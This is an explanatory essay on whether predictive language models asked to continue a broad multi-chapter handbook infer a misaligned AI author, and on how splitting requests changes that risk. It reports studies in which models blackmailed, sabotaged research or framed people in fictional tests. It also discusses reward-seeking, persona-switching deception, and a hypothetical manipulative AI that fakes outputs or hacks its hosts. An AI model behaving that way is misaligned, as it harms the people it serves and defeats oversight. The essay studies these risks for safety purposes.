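| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are close to chance. They are weak evidence that bad examples make a model worse, especially since the added documents made no difference on the held-out questions. The fall to 6% is much stronger evidence that good examples help.

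All four models then had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added bad examples only late in pre-training, some of the harm lasted.

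These were small models choosing between two short answers, and each version had only one training run. The post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use. Still, a model's concept of an AI can clearly change. It is harder to say whether a thousand stories about well-behaved assistants would also change what the model predicts an AI far beyond any in the stories would do.

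### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the same problem in larger models. Hubinger is a co-author, so two of the people behind the 2023 paper have since worked on giving an AI character better values. The experiments used fictional situations that tempted Claude to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to these temptations 22% of the time on average, and further training reduced the rate as follows:

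| Examples in the further training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with such explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

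The examples of advice were much less like the test than the text about similar temptations, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much of that text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misaligned rate was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs also cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. But those tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that the character would last through much more training on difficult technical work.

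Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour mainly to gaps in the earlier training. Most of the safety training used ordinary conversations, while the test gave the model tools to act with. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

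This matters for the handbook if writing it takes a model far from the situations its safety training covered. A project with hundreds of files and an AI editor under another name looks less like an ordinary conversation than a request for one chapter does, even if every chapter is harmless. None of these experiments included such a project, so it is only a plausible place for the problem to appear.

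Even an improved model may not consistently write as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on the constitution, the model still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios with similar temptations brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

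Lindsey, who works at Anthropic and co-wrote the paper on persona selection, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment is a promising exception, but its success on three kinds of temptation doesn't rule out failures elsewhere.

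Persona selection may not explain every failure either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, list it as one of seven possible reasons why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove a bad trait. They traced a Gemini model's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test largely to the older model that had written its training answers. Dropping some small sets of prompts left the trait in place, but having a different model answer them removed it. Something in the answers was passing on the trait, but the researchers could not identify it.

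### An AI author with good aims

A predictor could conclude that an AI wrote the handbook and still continue it safely. The handbook's breadth is evidence that its author isn't human, but not that its author is misaligned. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For example, an AI might care about things that no human cares about and still write an accurate chapter on heart surgery when asked.

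Existing assistants also give some reason to expect an AI author to behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want, but thought it would be a close call. Hubinger remained very worried about future models, though, and the 2023 argument concerns an AI more capable than any people have been able to examine.

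A user could try to make a good AI author more likely by stating in the context that the handbook's author is an AI with a long record of honest work. The record helps only if a misaligned AI would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose the odds of a misaligned author start at 1 to 9, and that such an author would reveal its misalignment on one task in a hundred. A clean record over a hundred tasks would multiply those odds by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and lower the probability from 10% to about 4%. If the misaligned author never revealed itself while observed, the probability would stay at 10%. Alice's proofs in Jermyn's example fail for the same reason.

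A story can rule out the possibility that an AI character is only pretending, which a record of behaviour can't, because a narrator can describe what the AI is thinking as it makes a choice. Kutasov and colleagues used narration this way, which may be part of why the stories helped. They are not sure which features of the stories mattered, and any set of stories about kind AIs might have worked just as well. The model also has to apply the lesson to the AI it is writing as, and the different answers about "Claude" and "you" suggest that it does so only partly.

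### When prediction stops being a good description

All of this assumes that an assistant still predicts what some character would write. In one version of that idea, further training is only conditioning, so the finished assistant still predicts text from the authors who best fit its training examples. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with an imaginary coin.

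In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip. The user would ask for a simple dice calculation if the coin came up heads, or for a program to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. A predictor of what users write should give heads and tails about the same probability. Claude continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave each result about half the probability, while the trained model favoured whichever result led to the task Claude preferred.

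The Assistant's preferences affected this text even though the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing it. The model might have preferences of its own, or its training might have made it predict that events will go the way the Assistant would like. The other characters the model writes might also have acquired the Assistant's traits. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in each case post-training changed more than which author the model imitates.

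Reinforcement learning could take a model further from prediction. Neural networks that began with random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on any human games. They play moves that win, whether or not any known player would have made them. A language model with enough training of this kind might likewise produce whatever text had scored well, without a character whose aims would explain it.

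Marks and colleagues show how a system could deceive even without imitating a liar. In their example, a model can write as Alice, who has information up to 2025, or as Bob, who has information only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob is telling the truth and Alice never answers the question, so identifying the author of each answer would not reveal that the system as a whole misleads the user.

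Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model might write the handbook to please whoever grades it, so the apparent author of the earlier chapters would matter much less. This would reduce both the danger from inferring a misaligned author and the protection offered by good AI characters in the training data.

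It is unclear how far current assistants have moved in this direction. Marks and colleagues had not noticed persona selection becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but this was an informal impression. This may also be getting harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may show less about why it gave an answer.

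### Where the original argument still applies

The argument applies most directly to base models, which have not been trained to write as the Assistant. It also applies to systems built to predict human work, such as the simulated alignment researchers of the 2023 proposal. Their users want to know what people would write. If ten chapters in the context make an AI the likelier author, the eleventh chapter is no longer a prediction of human work, even if that AI has excellent aims.

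Assistants can behave like base models when someone uses them outside a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, and it continued the text as if it were part of a code file instead of writing a poem. But some of the assistant training still applies in these cases. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, although nothing in the text mentioned an assistant.

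A user might also paste the ten chapters into an ordinary conversation and ask for an eleventh by the same author. The assistant has to write as one character imitating another, and the breadth of the chapters is again evidence about the character it should imitate. Marks and colleagues compare a similar arrangement to an actor playing a part. If the part were a misaligned AI, a faithful performance would be dangerous, and the user would be safer if Claude's own character showed through.

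## When does splitting a request make it safer?

A predictor can only take account of the text in its context. Someone who wants the ten-chapter handbook could split it into ten requests, one per chapter, each in its own context. The model then never receives the improbable combination. The request for the surgery chapter contains nothing about maritime law, so a surgeon remains the obvious author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting alignment research problems in the same way and running a separate prediction for each part, starting from circumstances that are fairly likely on their own.

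The wording of each request matters, because a request for chapter seven that includes the full table of contents reveals the breadth that the user wanted to hide. A user could still ask the predictor for an outline without making an AI author much more likely, since people often write lists of chapters.

Splitting also adds risk. Even a request for ordinary text carries some risk that the predictor will attribute the text to a misaligned AI, and ten requests carry that risk ten times.

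### One request or ten

Lucassen and Hubinger give formulas for both options in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. They assume, as before, that a manipulative AI would make sure the requested text appeared. Let o be the prior odds that such an AI exists, and x the chance that humans would produce a given part if it doesn't. The text multiplies the odds of the AI by 1/x, so the result is human work with probability 1/(1 + o/x). If a task has k independent parts, one request for all of them gives:

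P(all human, one request) = 1 / (1 + o/(x₁x₂…xₖ))

Separate requests have to succeed one by one, so their probabilities multiply:

P(all human, separate requests) = 1/(1 + o/x₁) × 1/(1 + o/x₂) × … × 1/(1 + o/xₖ)

With two parts, splitting is better when its denominator is smaller:

(1 + o/x₁)(1 + o/x₂) < 1 + o/(x₁x₂)

Expanding the left side, subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying by x₁x₂/o leaves a simple condition:

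x₁ + x₂ + o < 1

Splitting a task in two therefore helps only if humans would be fairly unlikely to produce the parts. Lucassen and Hubinger use the example of an easy part with x = 0.9 and a hard part with x = 0.1. The two values add up to 1, so a single request is slightly better whatever the prior. If o is 1 or more, meaning the AI is at least as likely as not to exist, splitting a task in two never helps.

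With more parts, the balance can change. These results use prior odds of 1 to 99:

| Number of parts | Chance that humans would produce each | All human, one request | All human, separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 38 | 0.9 | 64.4% | 65.4% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 15% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9% | 82% |

As in the handbook's earlier odds, each chapter in the last row is twice as probable from an AI as from a human. One request for all ten chapters doubles the odds of an AI author ten times. Each separate request doubles them only once, from 1/99 to 2/99, and the ten small risks add up to roughly 20/99.

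When x is 0.9, each additional part multiplies the odds in a single request by only 1.11, so they grow slowly at first. Every separate request, by contrast, adds a risk of about 1.1%, most of which comes from the prior. Splitting therefore becomes safer only once there are 38 parts. With ten parts, it becomes safer when x falls below about 0.77.

### Chapters that depend on each other

The formula for a single request multiplies the chances of the parts, which is correct only if they are independent. Lucassen and Hubinger note that dependence can make a single request better or worse. The product then has to give way to the actual probability that humans would produce the whole. When o is small and the parts are equally likely, splitting is better if:

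P(humans produce the whole) < x/k

For ten chapters with x = 0.9, the threshold is about 9%. If the chapters were independent, their joint probability would be 35%, which is above the threshold, so a single request would be safer. But the handbook's chapters have to share one voice and never contradict each other, which makes the whole much less likely than the product of the chapters' probabilities. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers for authors, teams and editors, humans had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the handbook. A single request would then yield human work only 9% of the time, compared with 89% for ten separate requests.

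Splitting is therefore most useful when each part of a document is plausible but the combination is not. If the chapters were on ten aspects of heart disease, one cardiologist might well have written them all. The whole document would then be more probable than the product of the chapters' separate probabilities, and splitting would add risk for no benefit.

### An AI that can't meet every condition

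Both formulas assume that a manipulative AI would know what the user was going to request and would always produce it. Jermyn questioned this in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. If the AI would produce the requested text only with probability p, the likelihood ratio would be p/x instead of 1/x, and when p is smaller than x, the request is evidence against the AI having produced the text. Hubinger and colleagues agree that no AI could match every request exactly, and that this makes requests safer than the formulas imply.

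The AI's success rate can also change which option is better. Suppose that humans would produce each of ten independent chapters half the time, and the AI would produce each one 60% of the time. A single request then yields human work with a probability of 94%, and separate requests yield it with a probability of 89%. If the AI always succeeded, those probabilities would be 9% and 82%, and splitting would be safer. The case for splitting therefore depends on how well a hidden AI could anticipate the request, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

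Jermyn suggested making requests harder to anticipate by choosing at random among several useful ones. Lucassen replied with a calculation in which this works no better than asking for any one of them. Suppose there are four suitable requests, no two of which could both come true, and each has a 1 in 8 chance of coming true through human effort. If the user picks one at random, the AI can prepare for the right one only a quarter of the time, so the ratio of the AI's chance of success to humans' chance is (1/4)/(1/8), or 2. If the user instead asks for any one of the four, humans would satisfy the request half the time and the AI always would, so the ratio is still 2.

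Randomising had no advantage over a broader request in this example. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea, but Jermyn accepted the practical lesson of using the least specific request that meets the need. A user who needs a handbook on any ten of thirty fields should say so, because choosing ten particular fields makes the text less likely without making it more useful.

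### Whether one bad chapter ruins the handbook

The separate-request formula gives the probability that every part is human work. That is the right measure if a single manipulated part is fatal, as Lucassen and Hubinger assume. For a handbook, the damage might instead depend on how many chapters are bad.

The case against splitting no longer holds if we measure safety by the average number of bad chapters. Splitting never raises that average, because the AI's odds are never higher for one part than for the whole. With ten chapters at x = 0.9, a single request has a 2.8% chance of producing ten bad chapters, which is an average of 0.28 bad chapters per request. Ten separate requests have an 11% chance of producing at least one bad chapter, but they produce an average of only 0.11 in total.

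The same assumption affects another of the paper's results. If the parts are independent, asking a predictor for the whole task is more likely to succeed than asking it for one part and having people do the other. With two chapters at x = 0.9, the mixed approach succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a single request. But the comparison counts a person failing to deliver a chapter as equally bad as an AI manipulating its readers. A publisher can replace a late author, so the mixed approach may be much safer than these figures suggest.

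Checking the parts could also make one bad result less damaging. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method for ordinary mistakes. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, so even a model that made one mistake in a hundred moves would soon fail.

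The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a language model, with only the information needed for that move. This created over a million places where the process could fail. But they also sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was a fixed number of votes ahead of every other answer. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of v votes selects the right answer with probability:

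pᵛ / (pᵛ + (1 − p)ᵛ)

The system completed the puzzle without an error. Voting worked because at each step the right move was more likely than any wrong one, which would not have been true of the entire sequence.

By the same calculation, splitting the handbook is safer. At x = 0.5, a separately requested chapter is human work with probability 99/101. If humans always gave one answer and the AI always gave another, requiring a lead of three votes would cut the chance of accepting the AI's answer from 2% to about 1 in 120,000. Voting on the entire handbook would raise that chance from 91% to 99.9%, because the AI is already the more likely author.

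This comparison is optimistic because each Towers of Hanoi move has one correct answer, while two surgeons would write chapters that differ in almost every sentence. A user could compare specific claims, such as drug doses, but a manipulative AI might get those right and mislead the reader elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that voting is safe only if producing a bad sample does no harm in itself. Their example of a harmful sample is a predicted AI that tries to hack the computers running the model.

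### How many requests are too many?

A risk that is small for one request can become large over many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the standard formula for the chance that at least one of n requests goes wrong, where pᵢ is the risk of each:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of requests, but people make billions of requests a day once the models are in use. If a failure happens once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests would have a 90% chance of missing it. A million requests would produce about 100 such failures.

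Hubinger and colleagues express the limit more simply. If each request has an independent probability p of producing the work of a deceptive AI, a user can make about 1/p requests before expecting to get such work. At a risk of 2% per chapter, that is 50 chapters, or five handbooks. The chance that at least one of those chapters is the work of a deceptive AI is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the user would have to stop after two chapters.

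The risks may not be independent, though. Suppose the model has effectively settled whether a deceptive AI is behind texts like these, but the user doesn't know which answer it has reached. If the user thinks there is a 2% chance that the answer is yes, the total risk is 2% however many requests the user makes. Either all the chapters come from the AI or none do. There are also cases in between, such as a one in ten chance that every request carries an independent risk of 20%, and a nine in ten chance that none carries any:

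| How requests share the risk | 10 requests | 50 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| One chance in ten of a 20% risk on every request | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Entirely shared, 2% in total | 2% | 2% | 2% |

These are the chances of getting at least one bad chapter. The expected number of bad chapters is two per 100 requests in every row, but sharing the risk concentrates them in fewer possible outcomes. This helps if one bad chapter is as harmful as fifty, but it hurts anyone relying on votes, because repeated samples will all give the same wrong answer.

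Lucassen and Hubinger expect risks to be correlated from the user's point of view, because a well-informed model is probably less uncertain about the world than the user is about the model. They say this could fail if a manipulative AI kept evidence of itself off the internet, leaving the model unsure whether that AI existed. The model might then attribute some chapters to people and others to the AI, so the total risk would grow with each request.

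The risk per request can also change over time. Hubinger and colleagues note that each unusual action people take because of a predictor's output makes the world look stranger, which slightly raises the probability a later predictor assigns to a hidden AI. They recommend a few actions with broad effects over many with narrow ones. By that reasoning, releasing forty astonishing handbooks could make a publisher's next request riskier, even if every chapter so far had been safe.

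### Splitting by subject, length or time

Splitting by subject gives each field its own request. This removes the evidence from breadth. It also removes the evidence from the chapters' matching style and terms, because no context contains two chapters. It suits the handbook well, since its chapters rarely depend on each other. But the surgery chapter can still be suspicious on its own.

Cutting text into shorter passages limits how much evidence one context can hold, whatever the subject. AI detectors need enough text for the same reason. On passages of 10 tokens, one of Janga and Zhan's detectors did no better than guessing.

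But a fairly short passage can still reveal its author. *SnapJudge* detected more than 80% of AI-written mathematical proofs under 100 words. Shortening a text can also cause false positives. When Janga and Zhan set another detector's threshold using 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token passages, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of human texts. Scores vary more when there is less text to average over. An ideal predictor would account for this variation, but a model relying on rough heuristics might not.

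Splitting by time is different because it limits the period that the predictor has to imagine. Hubinger and colleagues would ask for several short research projects that all begin now, instead of one long project that runs into a future where powerful AIs are more likely. If the chance of a dangerous AI appearing were a constant 5% a year, splitting would not reduce the risk, which would be 72% for one 25-year project and also for five independent five-year projects combined. But if the annual risk is 1% for the first five years and 10% after that, the long project has an 88% risk and the five short ones have a combined risk of 22%, because none of them reaches the more dangerous years.

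Splitting works only if the projects don't need each other's results. Ten specialists can write ten chapters at the same time, but a mathematician can't finish the last step of a proof without the earlier ones. Passing results from one request to the next can make the whole improbable again. Shortening the schedule without reducing the work also makes the result less plausible, since people are even less likely to produce a complete solution to alignment by next month than within ten years. For the handbook, each request should allow a realistic amount of time for its chapter.

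Splitting a request does not make a part safer if that part is superhuman by itself. In 2022, a single game of chess was evidence of a computer if the play was strong enough. Such a part can be very short. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The primes would fit in a paragraph, and a computer could check them almost instantly, but finding them would take far more computing power than anyone is known to have.

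One such chapter can account for most of a handbook's risk. Suppose nine independent chapters have x = 0.9 and the tenth has x = 0.001. With prior odds of 1 to 99, one request for all ten yields a fully human handbook 3.7% of the time, and ten separate requests raise this only to 8.1%. A single request for only the other nine chapters raises it to 97.5%.

### Asking for less

Leaving out the hardest chapter is an example of a simpler strategy that Hubinger and colleagues call asking for less. Requesting better work than a model can produce makes an AI author more likely without improving the result. A request that matches the model's ability is the safest one that still gets its best work. They call this boundary the capability elicitation frontier.

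They suggest finding this boundary by experiment. The user writes a series of requests, each describing a less likely text than the one before, and measures the quality of the results. For the surgery chapter, the requests might describe first a competent textbook, then the work of a leading specialist, then the best account anyone has ever written. If surgeons judged the second and third results equally good, the user should stop at the second. The experiment is itself risky, because the user can discover that a request went too far only by making it.

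Decision transformers offer more direct control. They learn to predict the score a piece of work will receive before producing it, so a user can ask for a particular score instead of the highest possible one. Hubinger and colleagues see this as a way to stay at the boundary, but also as dangerous if used carelessly, since a user could just as easily ask for a score far above anything in the training data.

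Lucassen and Hubinger give a limit for how unlikely a request can be before some other method is certain to be better:

minimum probability = prior odds of a manipulative AI × odds of success by the other method

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and a publisher has an even chance of getting the handbook by commissioning human authors. The minimum is 1/99, or about 1%. If commissioning works nine times out of ten, the minimum rises to 9/99, or about 9%. The paper stresses that sensible requests should stay far above this minimum, because these probability estimates could easily be wrong.

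For the handbook, dropping the requirement for a single voice can be better than splitting the request. That requirement made human authorship so unlikely in the earlier example. Without it, the chance that humans would produce the ten chapters rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4, because ordinary teams of specialists become plausible authors. One request for a handbook with ten named contributors and ten different styles would then yield human work 96% of the time, compared with 89% for ten separate requests. Separate requests would probably produce ten different styles anyway.

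## Can the pieces be joined without bringing the problem back?

To turn ten separately written chapters into a handbook, someone has to give them one voice, settle on common terms, remove contradictions and add cross-references, which means comparing the chapters with each other. If a model does this work, its context contains the combination that splitting the work kept out. The introduction is the extreme case, because its author has to know what is in all ten chapters.

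### Writing the chapters in order

One way to get a consistent handbook is to have the model write each chapter with the earlier ones in its context. The evidence for an AI author then builds up as the work goes on. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and a ratio of 2 per chapter, the probability that the predictor writes a given chapter as an AI would is:

| Chapter | Each chapter in its own context | Earlier chapters in view |
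|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 6 | 2% | 39% |
| 7 | 2% | 56% |
| 10 | 2% | 91% |

As before, an AI becomes the likelier author at the seventh chapter. On average, the predictor writes about four of the ten chapters as an AI would, compared with 0.2 when each chapter has its own context. The risk for the surgery chapter is 2% if it comes first and 91% if it comes last, so a user working this way is safer starting with the chapters in which bad advice would do the most harm.

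How much the probability of an AI author rises depends on what the user asks for and keeps. Suppose an AI always writes at expert level and a human does so half the time. If an ideal predictor starts with a 1% probability that the author is an AI, it will write an expert chapter about half the time, which raises the probability to about 2%. Otherwise it will write a weaker chapter, which lowers the probability to zero. The average is still 1%, so adding its own text to the context doesn't by itself make the predictor favor an AI author.

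The drift appears when the user discards weak chapters and tries again. Without this selection, only about 18 attempts in 1,000 would begin with seven expert chapters, and 10 of those 18 would have an AI author. There is a similar effect when the user supplies the headings, because few human authors would choose to follow heart surgery with maritime law.

Real models may drift even without selection. GPT-3.5 ended its article on the future of AI by naming "an AI writer" as the author, but when Hubinger and colleagues asked for the author at the start, it gave a human first name, Sophia. The model may have treated its own text as evidence that the author was an AI, but the researchers note that AI authors might be more likely to have a byline at the end.

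Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested more carefully how a model's earlier output affects what it writes next. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. They counted a new answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes could not directly cause new ones.

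The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same problem. A predictor would behave this way if it treated mistakes in its earlier output as evidence of how careful the author is, as it would the misspellings in the child's letter. The models could also simply be copying a pattern.

Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the earlier mistakes, which is encouraging because many current assistants reason this way. But ignoring a wrong sum is different from ignoring evidence about an author, and in the experiments by Desai and colleagues, reasoning made models better at identifying authors.

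Agents are language models that work through a task by taking actions, reading the results and deciding what to do next. They routinely read their own earlier output. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe how a single agent keeps one continuous record, so every step can draw on everything before it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that agents also feed flawed intermediate results into later decisions. An agent writing the handbook would probably save each chapter to a file and reread it before starting the next. Most agents are already trained to write as an AI, so for them the question is which AI the growing handbook suggests.

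### Research that appears overnight

Some work depends on earlier results. A researcher may need a year to reach one result and another year to build on it. To get the second year's work from a predictor, a user could ask for the first year's results, put them in a new context as finished work, and ask what the researcher did next. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers stringing predictions together in this way to get long periods of uninterrupted thought.

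Hubinger and colleagues argue against joining the pieces by starting each context with the research from earlier ones. The second context starts with a year of research already done, and that much research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The third starts with two years of research appearing overnight, which is less likely still. But the probability that a hidden AI was behind everything from the beginning stays roughly constant, because such an AI could fake any starting point.

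Suppose the probability of such an AI is one in a million, and each year of research that appears overnight makes the human explanation 100 times less likely. The odds of a hidden AI then rise to about 1 to 10,000 after the first round, 1 to 100 after the second, and even after the third. If people instead had three years to do the work, and a 50% chance of making the expected progress each year, the odds would be only about 8 in a million.

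The rise has a limit. Eventually the predictor should correctly attribute the research to a predictive model like itself. Hubinger and colleagues still consider this dangerous, because the predictor might expect such a model to be misaligned.

Changing or removing the dates doesn't solve the problem. If the user claims that the research is three years old, a well-informed predictor may assign that claim a lower probability because nobody has cited the research. If the user removes the dates, the text is consistent with years of work, but the predictor may then date it to the future, when powerful AIs are more likely to exist.

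Returning a model's text to it causes other problems. If the model recognises the text as its own, it may predict what it would say next, and then any continuation counts as a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues see this mainly as a usefulness problem that developers will have to fix anyway. They also worry that a model with a goal of its own might choose early answers that make later ones easier to predict. For example, it could write a first chapter so formulaic that the other nine almost follow from it.

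They conclude that these problems effectively rule out most forms of factored cognition, the practice of solving a large problem through many small tasks whose answers feed into other tasks. They would still ask a predictor for promising ways to divide the research into tasks that can run in parallel.

This conclusion seems too broad for tasks with ordinary answers. The odds of an AI author depend on how surprising each returned answer is, given the ones before it. Suppose an AI would always produce the returned answers. If people would produce each one 99.9% of the time, a thousand answers multiply the odds by only about 2.7. Ten answers that people would each produce half the time multiply them by 1,024. A long calculation of routine sums is therefore much safer to pass along than a short chain of discoveries.

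### Training on the joined work

Evidence in a context affects only that context, but training a model on the joined handbook may change its predictions everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training on AI-written text will make a predictor assign more probability to AI authors. If this raised the prior odds of an AI author from 1:99 to 1:9, the risk for a chapter requested on its own would rise from 2% to 18%, and splitting the next handbook would give much less protection.

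This is a problem for imitative amplification, a proposed way to train more capable models by factored cognition. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to imitate the combined answer, which it helped to produce, and repeat the process with the improved model.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a partial defence. If the model infers that it is in this process and predicts what the final, fully trained model will say, the developers should only be getting that model's output sooner than they would have by completing the training. The prediction should therefore be safe as long as the process is safe.

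The defence fails if the model predicts something else, such as a malign superintelligence pretending to take part in the process. One such prediction could corrupt everything that follows, because later models would be predicting the result of a process that now includes the superintelligence.

It can also fail if early predictions change the final result. Someone who wants to know how many words the handbook has can split the question by chapter, then by page, until each part is a simple count, and only one answer is consistent with all the counts. But if they want to know whether the handbook is reliable, they might split the question into whether reliable reviewers trust it, which depends on whether the handbook is reliable. "Yes" and "no" are then both consistent, and the result may depend on what an early model happened to predict. Hubinger and colleagues say that careful splitting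 could in theory prevent such loops, but that people may not always manage it.

### A human editor

If a person joins the chapters, no model has to process them together. The evidence of breadth and unity then never enters a model's context, which leaves only the small risk in each separate request. The editor still reads all ten chapters, so joining them by hand does not protect the editor from a chapter that is already manipulative.

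Rewriting ten specialist chapters in one voice is slow, as it is for any real team, and one editor can notice only so much. An editor can standardise terms without understanding heart surgery, but is unlikely to see that a method from soil chemistry would solve a surgeon's problem. The ten specialists behind an ordinary handbook could talk to each other, whereas information passes between the ten separate contexts only if the editor carries it.

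The editor could ask a model to compare two chapters at a time. The odds that a two-chapter request has an AI author are 4 to 99, or about 4%. Ten chapters make 45 pairs, so if the risks are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one comparison comes from an AI, not much better than the 91% for a single request with all ten chapters. But on average fewer than two of the 45 comparisons would be bad, and each would affect only two chapters. If only five pairs share any facts, the editor can skip the rest, and the chance of any bad comparison falls to 18%.

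Comparing pairs of chapters could also reveal useful connections between two fields. Finding a connection among four fields would usually require all four chapters in one context, where the probability of an AI author is already 14%.

### Passing on summaries

The model could receive a short summary of each earlier chapter instead of the full text. This removes most of the evidence from length, voice and expert detail. The evidence from breadth remains, because nine summaries still show nine unrelated fields. Suppose half of each chapter's doubling of the odds comes from breadth, so that a summary multiplies the odds by √2, or about 1.4. The probability that the tenth chapter has an AI author is then 31%, compared with 91% when the model sees the full chapters.

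A user could lower this further by passing on only what the next chapter needs, such as the agreed spelling of a chemical's name. But to choose those details well, someone has to know both the earlier chapters and the next one.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this problem when they tried to summarise whole books with models that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). They divided each book into short sections and had a model summarise them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. To help the model follow the story, they also gave it as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. Three rounds of combining were enough for books with hundreds of thousands of words.

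"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its method on 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries scored 6 more than 5% of the time and 5 more than 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. The model's full-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps that produced them, because errors accumulated at each level.

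Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Some mistakes came from the narrow context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model, which had only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also note that small signs of growing love or resentment may be too minor to appear in any chapter's summary, even when they add up to a main theme of the book. Better summaries of each part might not prevent this loss.

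Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs this method just to fit a book into the context window. But a user who keeps contexts narrow for safety accepts the same kind of loss. If four chapters of the handbook each briefly mention the same flaw in a measuring instrument, all four summaries may omit it, and the model would then write the fifth chapter without the information that the flaw is widespread.

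### When a summary loses nothing

Narrow contexts can work when a short summary contains everything that matters, as in the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved. The next move depends on where the disks are now, not on the full history of moves, so each call to the model contained only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call.

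The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that did not reason at length first, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. They also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, which they took as signs of confusion. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system still finished without an error. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks.

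The voting depended on small steps because votes counted together only if the answers matched exactly, and two samples are less likely to match when each contains more moves. By the researchers' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call. They suggest that another model could judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. A handbook would require this kind of judgment.

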